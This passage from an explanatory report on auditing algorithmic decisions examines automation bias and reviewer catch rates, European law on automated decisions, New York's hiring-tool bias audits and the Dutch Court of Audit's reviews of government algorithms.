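The second row is the clearest sign of automation bias, because the reviewer had the right answer and gave it up. Allegheny's screeners have at times rated the risk and severity of each case from 1 to 3, so an agency with similar ratings might only need to collect them before displaying the score. Each case takes longer this way, and some people will defend their first answer even when the software is right. An agency could limit these drawbacks by using the procedure for only a sample of cases.

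Review times are easy to collect and can show that reviewers had too little time for a proper review. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. If a case file takes three minutes to read and most approvals take 20 seconds, the reviewers aren't reading the files in full. Long times are less informative, since a reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

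In a blind second review, a second person decides a sample of past cases without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. This can find errors that the organisation did not plant. The sample has to include approvals, where any missed errors will be, and should also include overrides. In the invented benefits system from the first section, reviewers approved 9,900 outputs and overrode 100. If second reviewers examined 300 of the approvals, they would expect to find about 14 errors, which suggests around 460 among all the approvals. If they also examined every override, they would find 40 right and 60 wrong. The estimated catch rate is then 40 / (40 + 460), or 8%, though with a sample of 300 it could plausibly be from 5% to 13%.

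This calculation assumes that the second reviewers are right. In child welfare, two experienced people can read the same file and reasonably disagree, so the agency should have more than one person examine the disputed cases and should report how often they agree.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose reviewers catch every planted error. Their true miss rate could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If the miss rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

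```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If no planted errors are missed, the upper bound is about 14% with 20 errors, about 5% with 60 and about 1% with 300. A single miss in 60 raises the bound to nearly 8%, so an organisation should choose *n* in advance and not stop testing as soon as the result looks good.

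The bound applies to the reviewers as a group. If six people each receive 10 of the 60 planted errors and catch them all, the upper bound on any one person's miss rate is about 26%, so a careless reviewer could catch all 10 by chance.

### Why planted errors must resemble real ones

The 3/n rule accounts for chance but not for unrealistic tests. If the planted errors are absurd, such as a newborn with a criminal record, reviewers may catch all 60 and still miss most of the software's real mistakes. Even realistic errors can mislead if they are planted in easy cases, because the software's real mistakes are often in cases that people also find difficult.

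Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 cases are easy and 1,000 are hard:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Software's error rate | 1% | 31% | 4% |
| Software's errors | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Reviewers' miss rate | 10% | 90% | 72% |
| Errors missed | 9 | 279 | 288 |

If an auditor planted errors in randomly chosen cases, 90% of the errors would be in easy cases. Reviewers would miss 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18% of the planted errors, so the auditor would report a catch rate of 82%. But reviewers miss 72% of the software's own errors, so the real catch rate is 28%.

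Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a measure of this problem for software security. He divides a checker's miss rate on a system's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. A ratio of 1 means the checker's failures are independent of the system's, and a higher ratio means the two tend to fail together. In the example, the ratio is 72 / 18 = 4. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, which is another reason to record a judgement first.

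The best source of planted errors is therefore the system's own past mistakes. An agency can take mistakes that appeals or blind reviews have uncovered, change the identifying details, and put the cases back in the queue in roughly the proportions in which the mistakes occur. It should include both scores that are too high and scores that are too low, because Allegheny's screeners were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Planting only those would have led the agency to overestimate how well its reviewers caught errors. Planted errors can't fully replace blind review of ordinary cases, because they omit mistakes that nobody has discovered.

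### What European law would require an organisation to show

Allegheny County's records are an example of the kind of evidence that European organisations may need, although the county is not subject to EU law. None of the following rules sets a minimum catch rate.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation that says the article doesn't apply because its staff review each output should be able to show that the review is real. The catch rate, together with proof that reviewers meet the four conditions for human control, is much better evidence of this than the override rate. Where an exception permits automation, people can often demand human intervention and contest the decision, so the organisation should also measure how often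 these requests lead to a wrong decision being corrected.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score a bank used in deciding whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. A company can therefore come under Article 22 even though a different company makes the final decision.

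The court didn't provide a formula for "strongly". Counting how often decisions agree with the score can overstate its influence, because a loan officer might reach the same conclusion independently. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores. The score changes only 5 decisions in 100 if officers who can't see it would refuse 90% of the same applicants, but 55 if they would refuse 40%. A bank could estimate this effect by withholding the score in a random sample of applications, much as the western county's computer system did by accident every afternoon. Even if the effect is small, Article 22 might still apply, because a court might look at the bank's rules and ordinary practice instead.

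In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on what people can learn about an automated decision. An Austrian woman had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex mathematical formula would not suffice. It suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Allegheny's screeners tried something similar when they reran the tool with altered inputs, but families there aren't allowed to know their scores.

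An organisation could test its explanations by giving them to people unfamiliar with the system and asking which facts mattered and what change would have led to a different result. It could then run the altered case through the software and count the correct answers. It should also check that each explanation matches the software version and data used in that case, since a clear account of the wrong calculation would mislead people.

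Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use, although these duties do not yet apply. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. A training certificate shows only that overseers have been told about automation bias, but an organisation can test most of these abilities by measuring how many planted errors overseers catch, how often an output makes them abandon a correct judgement, and how long they take to stop the system in a drill.

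Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, an organisation should also compare final decisions with those the software would have made alone. The invented benefits system would fail that comparison because its reviewers introduced more errors than they corrected.

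## New York City's hiring-tool law: an audit that measures one number

In the cases so far, people discovered the faults only after the systems were in use. New York City has tried to expose one kind of fault through regular audits. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, and expresses the result as an impact ratio.

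### What employers have to do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. This can include software that only sorts applications before the first interview, but not software that searches for people who haven't applied yet.

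An employer that uses a covered tool for a New York job must hire an independent auditor. The auditor must not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop or use the tool. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer then publishes a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio.

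Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. They must tell candidates which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess and how to request a reasonable accommodation, for example for a disability. They do not have to offer a human alternative to candidates who don't need an accommodation.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so an employer can't easily work out what a breach would cost.

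### Calculating the impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor makes two divisions:

```
selection rate = candidates selected from a group / all candidates in that group

impact ratio   = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group
```

If a tool selects 90 of 300 men and 40 of 200 women, the results are:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 200 |
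| Selected | 90 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.67 |

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not a legal limit. The tool would have needed to select 48 women (24%) instead of 40 to reach 0.8.

Under Local Law 144, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67 only has to publish the figure and can keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and a rejected candidate could use the published figure in a lawsuit under one of them, but DCWP can fine an employer only for a missing audit or notice, not for a bad result. The City of New York's rule on bias audits illustrates the method with a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33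 in that example, and the rule includes no comment on the figure.

The same example shows how unstable the ratio can be. Only 12 of the 168 applicants are Asian women, and some groups contain just four people, so a different result for one person changes the group's rate by 25 percentage points. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but four people out of 168 is 2.4%.

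For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap between groups in who gets interviewed. Suppose half of the 300 men and half of the 200 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 50 and 45 of them are men, the interview rates are 15% for men and 2.5% for women. The ratio of those rates is 0.17, and the employer never has to publish it.

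### What a rejected candidate can't learn from it

In the first example, the tool rejected 160 women. None of them could learn from the ratio whether the tool marked her down for a gap in employment or misread a date on her CV, because the auditor calculates the ratio from four totals. It would still be 0.67 if no recruiter had the authority to reconsider a rejected application, or if the employer had deleted all 500 applications after the auditor counted them. An employer can therefore meet every requirement of the audit with a reconstruction rate and a catch rate of zero.

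A good ratio doesn't show that the decisions were good, because software that picked names at random would also tend to select men and women at about the same rate. One comment in the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that bias and fairness "cannot be boiled down to a simple impact ratio", and that an auditor must also consider whether the scores are valid, meaning whether they measure what they should. A low ratio, such as 0.67, is a good reason to investigate a tool, but it doesn't prove that the tool discriminates, because it can result from a real difference in relevant qualifications among the applicants.

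The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool is worse than the recruiters it replaced. Wright and colleagues note that no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers. A candidate who sees a ratio of 0.67 and applies elsewhere may be screened by recruiters whose ratio, if measured, would be 0.5.

### Pooled, missing and invented data

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. Many of the weaknesses they describe do not break the rules.

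An audit can pool data from several employers that use the same tool. For example, one employer's version might select 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.50. If the other employers select 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women, the pooled rates are 40% and 38%, a ratio of 0.95. The first employer may post the pooled ratio because it contributed data to the audit. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

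Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and the rules forbid auditors to infer it. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants. To see how much the gaps could matter, the researchers assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If that group has *s* selected candidates out of *n*, and *x* applicants are unknown, its selection rate lies between these limits:

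```
s / (n + x)   and   (s + x) / (n + x)
```

If a tool selects 30% of men and 54 of 200 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. With another 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 54/250 to 104/250. If the men's rate stays the same, the ratio could be from 0.72 to 1.39.

Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%. That is a more reasonable estimate, though people who decline to answer may well differ from those who answer.

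When an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data, but DCWP sets no standard for that data. About one in six audit reports used test data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so their audits could not show whether the hiring tool treated the groups alike.

### Leaving the law by pointing to human discretion

The employer first has to decide whether the law applies to its tool. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the phrase "substantially assist or replace" to cases where the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

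Two employers could buy the same software and consider the same three things about every applicant:

| | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the software's score | 40% | 33% |
| Weight of the interview | 30% | 34% |
| Weight of a work sample | 30% | 33% |
| Does the law apply? | Yes | No |

The second employer doesn't have to provide an audit or a notice, as long as it never uses the score to overrule the other two. Few employers set their weights so exactly, and many could say that recruiters look at the score along with everything else. They don't have to show that the recruiters ever disagree with it. Planted errors or a blind second review would help to test whether that discretion is real. Wright and colleagues found that the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's view of its own tool.

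The definition sensibly gives employers a reason to rely less on software, but an employer can also fall outside it by changing how it describes its hiring process, without changing who gets hired. Some employers have also treated the definition as exempting more than it does. Wright and colleagues found statements telling applicants that the company did not rely solely on such tools, but the law still applies if the tool's score counts for more than any other factor.

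### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues tested how easily a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or retail jobs. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent only to applicants.

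The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may use no such tools, or may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Others may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit they prefer not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, because an outsider can't treat a missing audit as a breach when only the employer knows whether it needed one. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

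The compliance rate is therefore almost impossible to estimate. It could be anywhere from less than 5%, if all 391 employers had covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 with audits did. Searching the websites more thoroughly would hardly narrow this range, because the information about which employers had covered tools is inside the companies.

An employer with a bad result may also save money by not posting it. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers were withholding bad results, though Wright and colleagues say their data can't prove this.

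Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. That is much higher than 9 in 386, partly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two. If each had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of full audits would still contain at least one. An employer can therefore truthfully quote the share of ratios below 0.8, while a critic quotes the much higher share of audits that contain one.

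### Re-examining the enforcer's sample

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints to find breaches. Its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told a city council committee in June 2025 that it had not received a significant number of complaints. She also said in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task.

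A low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply, because a candidate who receives no notice is unlikely to know that software screened her. DCWP asks people who complain to name the tool, but its guidance does not list the tool's name among the things a notice must contain.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper, a law firm, summarizes the findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's hotline, which failed to route 75% of them to DCWP. People could also complain online, so misrouted calls explain only part of the lack of complaints.

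The Comptroller's auditors then repeated DCWP's review of 32 bias audits that companies had posted. DCWP had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP's reviewers had not used the agency's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether there was a violation.

If there were exactly 17 real breaches, including the one DCWP found, the agency caught 1 in 17, or about 6%. The true rate is uncertain because the 17 were potential problems, and some might turn out not to be breaches once the employer explained. They also may not involve 17 companies, since one audit can have several faults.

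This method works for almost any regulator. Ideally, the examiner draws a random sample of closed files and reviews them without seeing the regulator's conclusions. The regulator should be able to answer each disagreement, because some will come from a different reading of the law rather than careless work. The examiner also needs copies of what the regulator saw. Gerchick and colleagues found employers posting each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so an examiner who checked the website a year later could be reviewing a different document.

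All 32 companies had posted an audit, so the Comptroller's comparison doesn't cover employers that should have posted one and didn't. To find those, an inspector would have to ask employers that had posted nothing how they use their software. Wright and colleagues say the law gives DCWP no power to open such investigations on its own initiative.

### The city's reply and what changed in 2026

DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, "where appropriate", interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations, which would still usually require a complaint first, could be the most useful step because an inspector might see that a supposedly minor score decides who gets an interview.

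Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, took over as DCWP commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert, tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and notes that the agency has more money and staff. It covers DCWP's work in general, so it's only weak evidence of what will happen with hiring tools. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

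The definition of a covered tool appears unchanged. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment to the rule.

Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An Illinois employer with a ratio of 0.67 might therefore have to defend the tool, whereas Local Law 144 requires a New York employer only to publish the number. But New York's rule gives outsiders a number they would otherwise have to obtain through a lawsuit.

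### The case for a narrow audit

The audit is inexpensive. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software they built to automate the required tests, and a small employer could do the basic divisions in a spreadsheet. The formula is the same for every tool, so the results are in principle comparable. When the counts are public, the arithmetic is also hard to falsify unnoticed, because anyone can check it with a calculator. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which the stated selection rate did not match the number of people selected.

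A broader audit would depend much more on the auditor's judgement, and the employer usually pays the auditor. An opinion that a company's explanations are "adequate" is much harder for an outsider to check than a calculation such as 40 divided by 200. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even under the present rules, auditors decide for themselves how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

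These advantages depend on the data and on everyone using the formula the same way. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. The city could fix much of this without widening the audit. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format that keeps old versions.

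The law may also have changed what employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. Whether applicants are better off depends on how fairly recruiters choose without these tools, and nobody has to measure that.

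The city could keep the impact ratio and add two counts that are nearly as easy to check. The employer would report how often recruiters changed the tool's result, and the auditor would report how many of 50 randomly chosen rejections could be reconstructed from the employer's records. This would take far less work than a full governance audit like those of the Dutch Court of Audit. If recruiters had changed none of 5,000 results, that would raise doubts about how much discretion they exercised. But an employer that considers itself exempt would report neither count, so the city would first have to widen the definition of the tools the law covers. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer says it uses the result.

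## The Dutch Court of Audit: testing how government algorithms are governed

New York's hiring audits compare selection rates between groups. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the national audit office, examines more broadly whether a government body is in control of its algorithm. It checks whether the body knows what the software does, who can change it and whom it might treat unfairly. The Court's work on algorithms coincided with a scandal over childcare benefits.

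### The risk model in the childcare benefits affair

In April 2013, the Dutch benefits office began using a risk model to choose which applications its caseworkers should examine by hand. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) explains that the model scored applications by their risk of containing errors, and the office sent the highest-scoring ones to caseworkers. The number it sent depended on how many staff were available, so an application that was checked by hand one month might not have been checked in a busier month.

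The model used nationality as an input, which the Dutch privacy regulator later ruled discriminatory. The tax authority also kept secret blacklists of people it suspected of fraud, sometimes based on unsubstantiated signals. According to an article archived by the AI Incident Database, being listed raised a family's risk score, and people could not find out why they were on a list.

The Court describes how the model selected applications, but not what the office told caseworkers about the reasons for a high score. A caseworker who knows only that the software picked an application may assume something is wrong with it, but one who knew that nationality had contributed to the score could have objected.

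Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that the authorities penalised families on mere suspicion of fraud and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. One mother, Chermaine Leysner, received a demand in 2012 to repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008. The model was not yet in use, so it can't have caused that demand, and removing it would not have fixed every problem. Amnesty International, quoted by DutchNews.nl (2021), said that parents had no effective remedy.

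The office stopped using the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with privacy law, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Parliament passed a motion calling for an end to discriminatory algorithms. The Court cited the motion as one sign of the concern behind its 2022 audit.

### What the framework asks

The Court had introduced its audit framework in its January 2021 report, *Understanding algorithms*. The report found that the government designed its algorithms around its own interests rather than those of citizens. INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* notes that audit offices had few guidelines for judging whether a government used algorithms responsibly.

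The framework contains 63 questions, each paired with a risk. Eight concern governance and accountability, 24 the model and data, 15 privacy and 16 IT controls. The Court covers the fifth part, ethics, by linking principles such as fairness and human autonomy to questions in the other four parts, rather than giving ethics questions of its own.

The audited body must explain how it has limited each risk and support its answer with documents. For example:

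| Part | Sample question | Useful evidence | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Has the body recorded its agreements with outside suppliers? | The contract and records of the supplier's performance | The contract has no clear terms about the algorithm |
| Model and data | Does the body make sure that its model does not create bias? | A comparison of results between groups | Nobody has made the comparison |
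| Privacy | Has the body assessed the privacy risks, where this applies? | A completed data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | The body needed an assessment and has none |
| IT controls | Does the body change access rights when staff leave or change jobs? | A list of accounts, checked against current staff | Former staff can still alter the algorithm |
| Ethics (human autonomy) | Do automated decisions comply with the law? | The legal basis and the procedure for human review | The law requires human review and there is none |

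The Court rates each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then rates the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective safeguard means a high risk by default, but the auditors can lower the rating if the context or another safeguard justifies it. At least two people make the assessment before the whole team discusses it. The audited body sees the result and can reply with more evidence.

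The Court's overview lists 12 important elements, and an algorithm fails if a high risk remains on any one of them. This rule makes sense for security, since one unprotected account may be enough to corrupt the data. But the verdict alone doesn't show whether a body has one serious gap or six.

Only one of the framework's 63 questions is linked to the principle that people should be able to check an algorithm's decisions, and it concerns whether automated decisions are lawful. No question covers how often officials change a result or how many errors they catch. A body could therefore meet the framework even if its officials caught very few errors.

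### How nine algorithms did

For its 2022 audit, the Court chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought were particularly likely to be badly managed. It also wanted a range of policy areas and techniques, and every algorithm had to be in use. It initially selected the childcare benefits model but dropped it because the office had already switched it off.

Three of the nine met the framework:

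| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Met the framework? | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence authority (CBR) | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Yes | |
| Fine collection agency (CJIB) | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Yes | |
| Inlichtingenbureau, a data exchange body | Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Yes | |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores applications for pandemic support | No | IT controls |
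| Benefits office | Helps assess housing benefit applications | No | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | No | IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | No | Supplier, bias, privacy, IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | No | Supplier, IT controls |
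| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | Bias, privacy, IT controls |

All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, but so were four of the six that failed. The six bodies whose algorithms failed did not know whether access to the algorithm and its data was limited to staff who needed it. In most of the nine cases, nobody checked for bias. The Court therefore couldn't rule out bias, but it also didn't show that any of the algorithms discriminated.

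Some bodies also assumed that everything was working if the system reported no errors. This is risky because an application can disappear without an error message. The simplest way to notice is to compare the number of applications with the number of decisions. If 10,000 applications go in and 9,990 decisions come out, ten people have not received a decision.

### Pandemic support: fast approvals that nobody evaluated

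The Netherlands Enterprise Agency used a risk model to process applications from businesses that had lost revenue during the pandemic. The model compared each application with other government records, such as tax returns. If it rated the risk as low, for example because the amount was small and nothing suggested abuse, it approved the application without involving an official, and the business received the money within five days.

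High-risk and complex applications went to an official, with advice on what to check, such as missing or contradictory information. The official reviewed the whole application, could ask for more details, and then approved or rejected it. The algorithm never rejected an application by itself, but a business that had abused the scheme before always had to wait for a manual check.

This is a sensible division of work, and the advice gave officials something specific to verify. But the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. The Court concluded that nobody could say whether the agency had approved or rejected these applications correctly.

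Even so, the agency says in Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), a collection of official replies, that the Court had rated both its governance and its data and model as fully effective. If that is right, an algorithm can do well on the part of the framework closest to accuracy even though nobody has measured how often its decisions are correct.

The agency could have estimated this with a blind second review of a random sample of decisions, including automatic approvals, which no official had seen.

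### Passport photos: software that its owner could not check

The National Office for Identity Data uses image recognition software to help judge whether a passport photo is good enough. The office had outsourced the software's development and management under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. As a result, it couldn't check whether the software still worked as intended, and neither the office nor the Court knew which characteristics of a photo the software used.

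The Court warned that the software might reject photos of people of some nationalities more often than others. The Court had no evidence of such a difference, but the office had none to rule it out.

The office replied that it had since carried out a privacy assessment and that the supplier had agreed not to change the algorithm without the office's knowledge. It also argued that a person always makes the final decision and can ignore the software, and that nobody had complained. As with New York's hiring tools, the lack of complaints is weak evidence, since people may not know that software was involved. The human check protects better against single errors than against bias, because a clerk who looks at one photo at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern.

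The office could test for this without seeing the code. Suppose experts choose 500 acceptable photos from each of two groups, and the software rejects 10 from the first group and 40 from the second. The rejection rates are 2% and 8%, so the office would have good reason to demand an explanation from the supplier.

### The replies: every algorithm stays in use

Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, called the Court's verdict firm and promised to address the shortcomings. She also asked the departments to have their own IT and privacy officers examine whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms in the meantime. The officers concluded that it was in every case. Switching off an algorithm can do harm, for example by delaying payments to struggling businesses, but they were judging systems that their own organisations or ministries ran.

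The police raised the most objections. They said their algorithm predicts crime in areas and makes no decisions about individuals, so the Court was wrong to present it as high-risk. They also said the Court had applied the GDPR even though a separate law covers police data, and that staff always review the predictions.

The legal objection deserves a proper answer, because auditors should test a system against the right law. The other two objections are less convincing. Predicting crime in an area can affect the people who live there, even if the prediction names nobody. The Court was concerned that the algorithm learns from historical data. If the police used to patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they probably recorded more crime there, and the algorithm's predictions may then lead them back. An officer who reviews the map can't tell from it how much of the pattern comes from past patrols.

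The Social Insurance Bank objected that the framework was designed mainly for self-learning systems, while its own algorithm applies fixed rules. Some questions, such as those about training data, are irrelevant to fixed rules. But the bank failed on IT controls, which any software needs, and three other simple algorithms passed.

The housing benefit algorithm is part of a system that pays €15.8 billion a year to 5.7 million households, according to government answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The benefits office argued that the general security of its IT environment also protected the algorithm, but the Court thought that government bodies relied too often on general controls when algorithms need specific protection. An auditor could settle the dispute by asking for a list of everyone who can change the housing benefit rules and why each person needs that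 access.

In its afterword, the Court called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying and suggested that the responsible minister ask them to address the risks. The Court could not force either body to change its algorithm, so any consequences depended on ministers and parliament.

### The 2024 survey

Two years later, the Court asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they had used or tried in the past five years. All of them responded, and Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) reports the results:

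| Finding | Number of systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 120 of 433 reported | 28% |
| In the public algorithm register | 22 of 433 reported | 5% |
| Organisation had assessed the risks | 132 of 287 in use or on trial | 46% |
| Organisation rated the system high-risk | 30 of 287 in use or on trial | 10% |
| Organisation did not know whether the system met expectations | 42 of 120 in use | 35% |

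The 5% figure may understate how well organisations registered their systems, because the 433 systems include 141 that organisations had stopped using or testing, and not every system has to be in the register. But even if all 22 registered systems were among the 120 in use, they would make up only 18% of them.

The organisations did not know whether anyone had assessed the risks of another 74 systems. If someone had assessed all 74, the assessed share would rise from 46% to 72%. However, an assessment that an organisation can't find is unlikely to influence how it uses the system. Most of the reported assessments were about privacy, so they may not have covered whether the results were right.

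Organisations also have a reason to underestimate risks, because the EU's AI Act imposes much stricter duties on high-risk systems. Three organisations rated their fingerprint-matching systems differently, one as minimal risk, one as limited risk and one as high risk. The Court points out that they may use the systems for different purposes, which can change the correct rating.

The Court did not verify any of these answers. Its definition of AI also excluded software that follows fixed rules, so the Court would not have counted a Dutch version of Robodebt.

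### Later audits

The Court has continued to audit individual algorithms. Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) says that the Court would examine three that year, as in previous years. The Algemene Rekenkamer's audit of the Justice Ministry for 2025 examines iTrechter, another police algorithm.

In answers to parliament in June 2025, the Algemene Rekenkamer said it had seen risks of unauthorised access to government systems for years, and that there was still no overall picture of how well the government controlled its IT. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025) records that parliament asked every ministry for a plan to register its high-impact algorithms and high-risk AI.

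### How far the method can be trusted

The audits are thorough but slow. At three a year, the Court would need 40 years to examine the 120 AI systems in use in 2024, not counting rule-based software. The Court chose the nine algorithms for its 2022 audit because it suspected problems, so it warned against drawing conclusions about the whole government. Even if it had chosen them at random, six failures out of nine would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 30% to 93%.

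The Court relies mainly on documents and interviews, and the audited bodies know about the audit in advance. A body's result may therefore depend more on the quality of its records than on how well it is run. Letting the bodies respond to the draft report helps correct mistakes. The draft of the 2022 report wrongly said that the National Office for Identity Data had no public privacy policy, and the Court removed the statement when the office proved otherwise. But a body has little reason to point out errors that favour it.

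Auditors applying the framework to the earlier cases would probably have found that Fujitsu's staff had excessive access to Horizon, because they would have checked whether the number of administrator accounts was reasonable and whether the audited body could identify who made a change. They would also have checked the legal basis for processing data, but could still have accepted false assurances, as the Ombudsman did with Robodebt. Australia's aged-care tool might do well on the question about automated decisions, because the law prevents assessors from overriding the result.

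What an auditor can measure depends on what she is allowed to see:

| Access | What she can find out |
|---|---|
| Published policies and registers | What the body has chosen to disclose |
| Internal documents and interviews | Whether staff say they took the required steps, and can show it |
| The software itself | Which inputs it uses and how it handles test cases |
| Case files and logs | How many past decisions she can reconstruct, and how many seem wrong |

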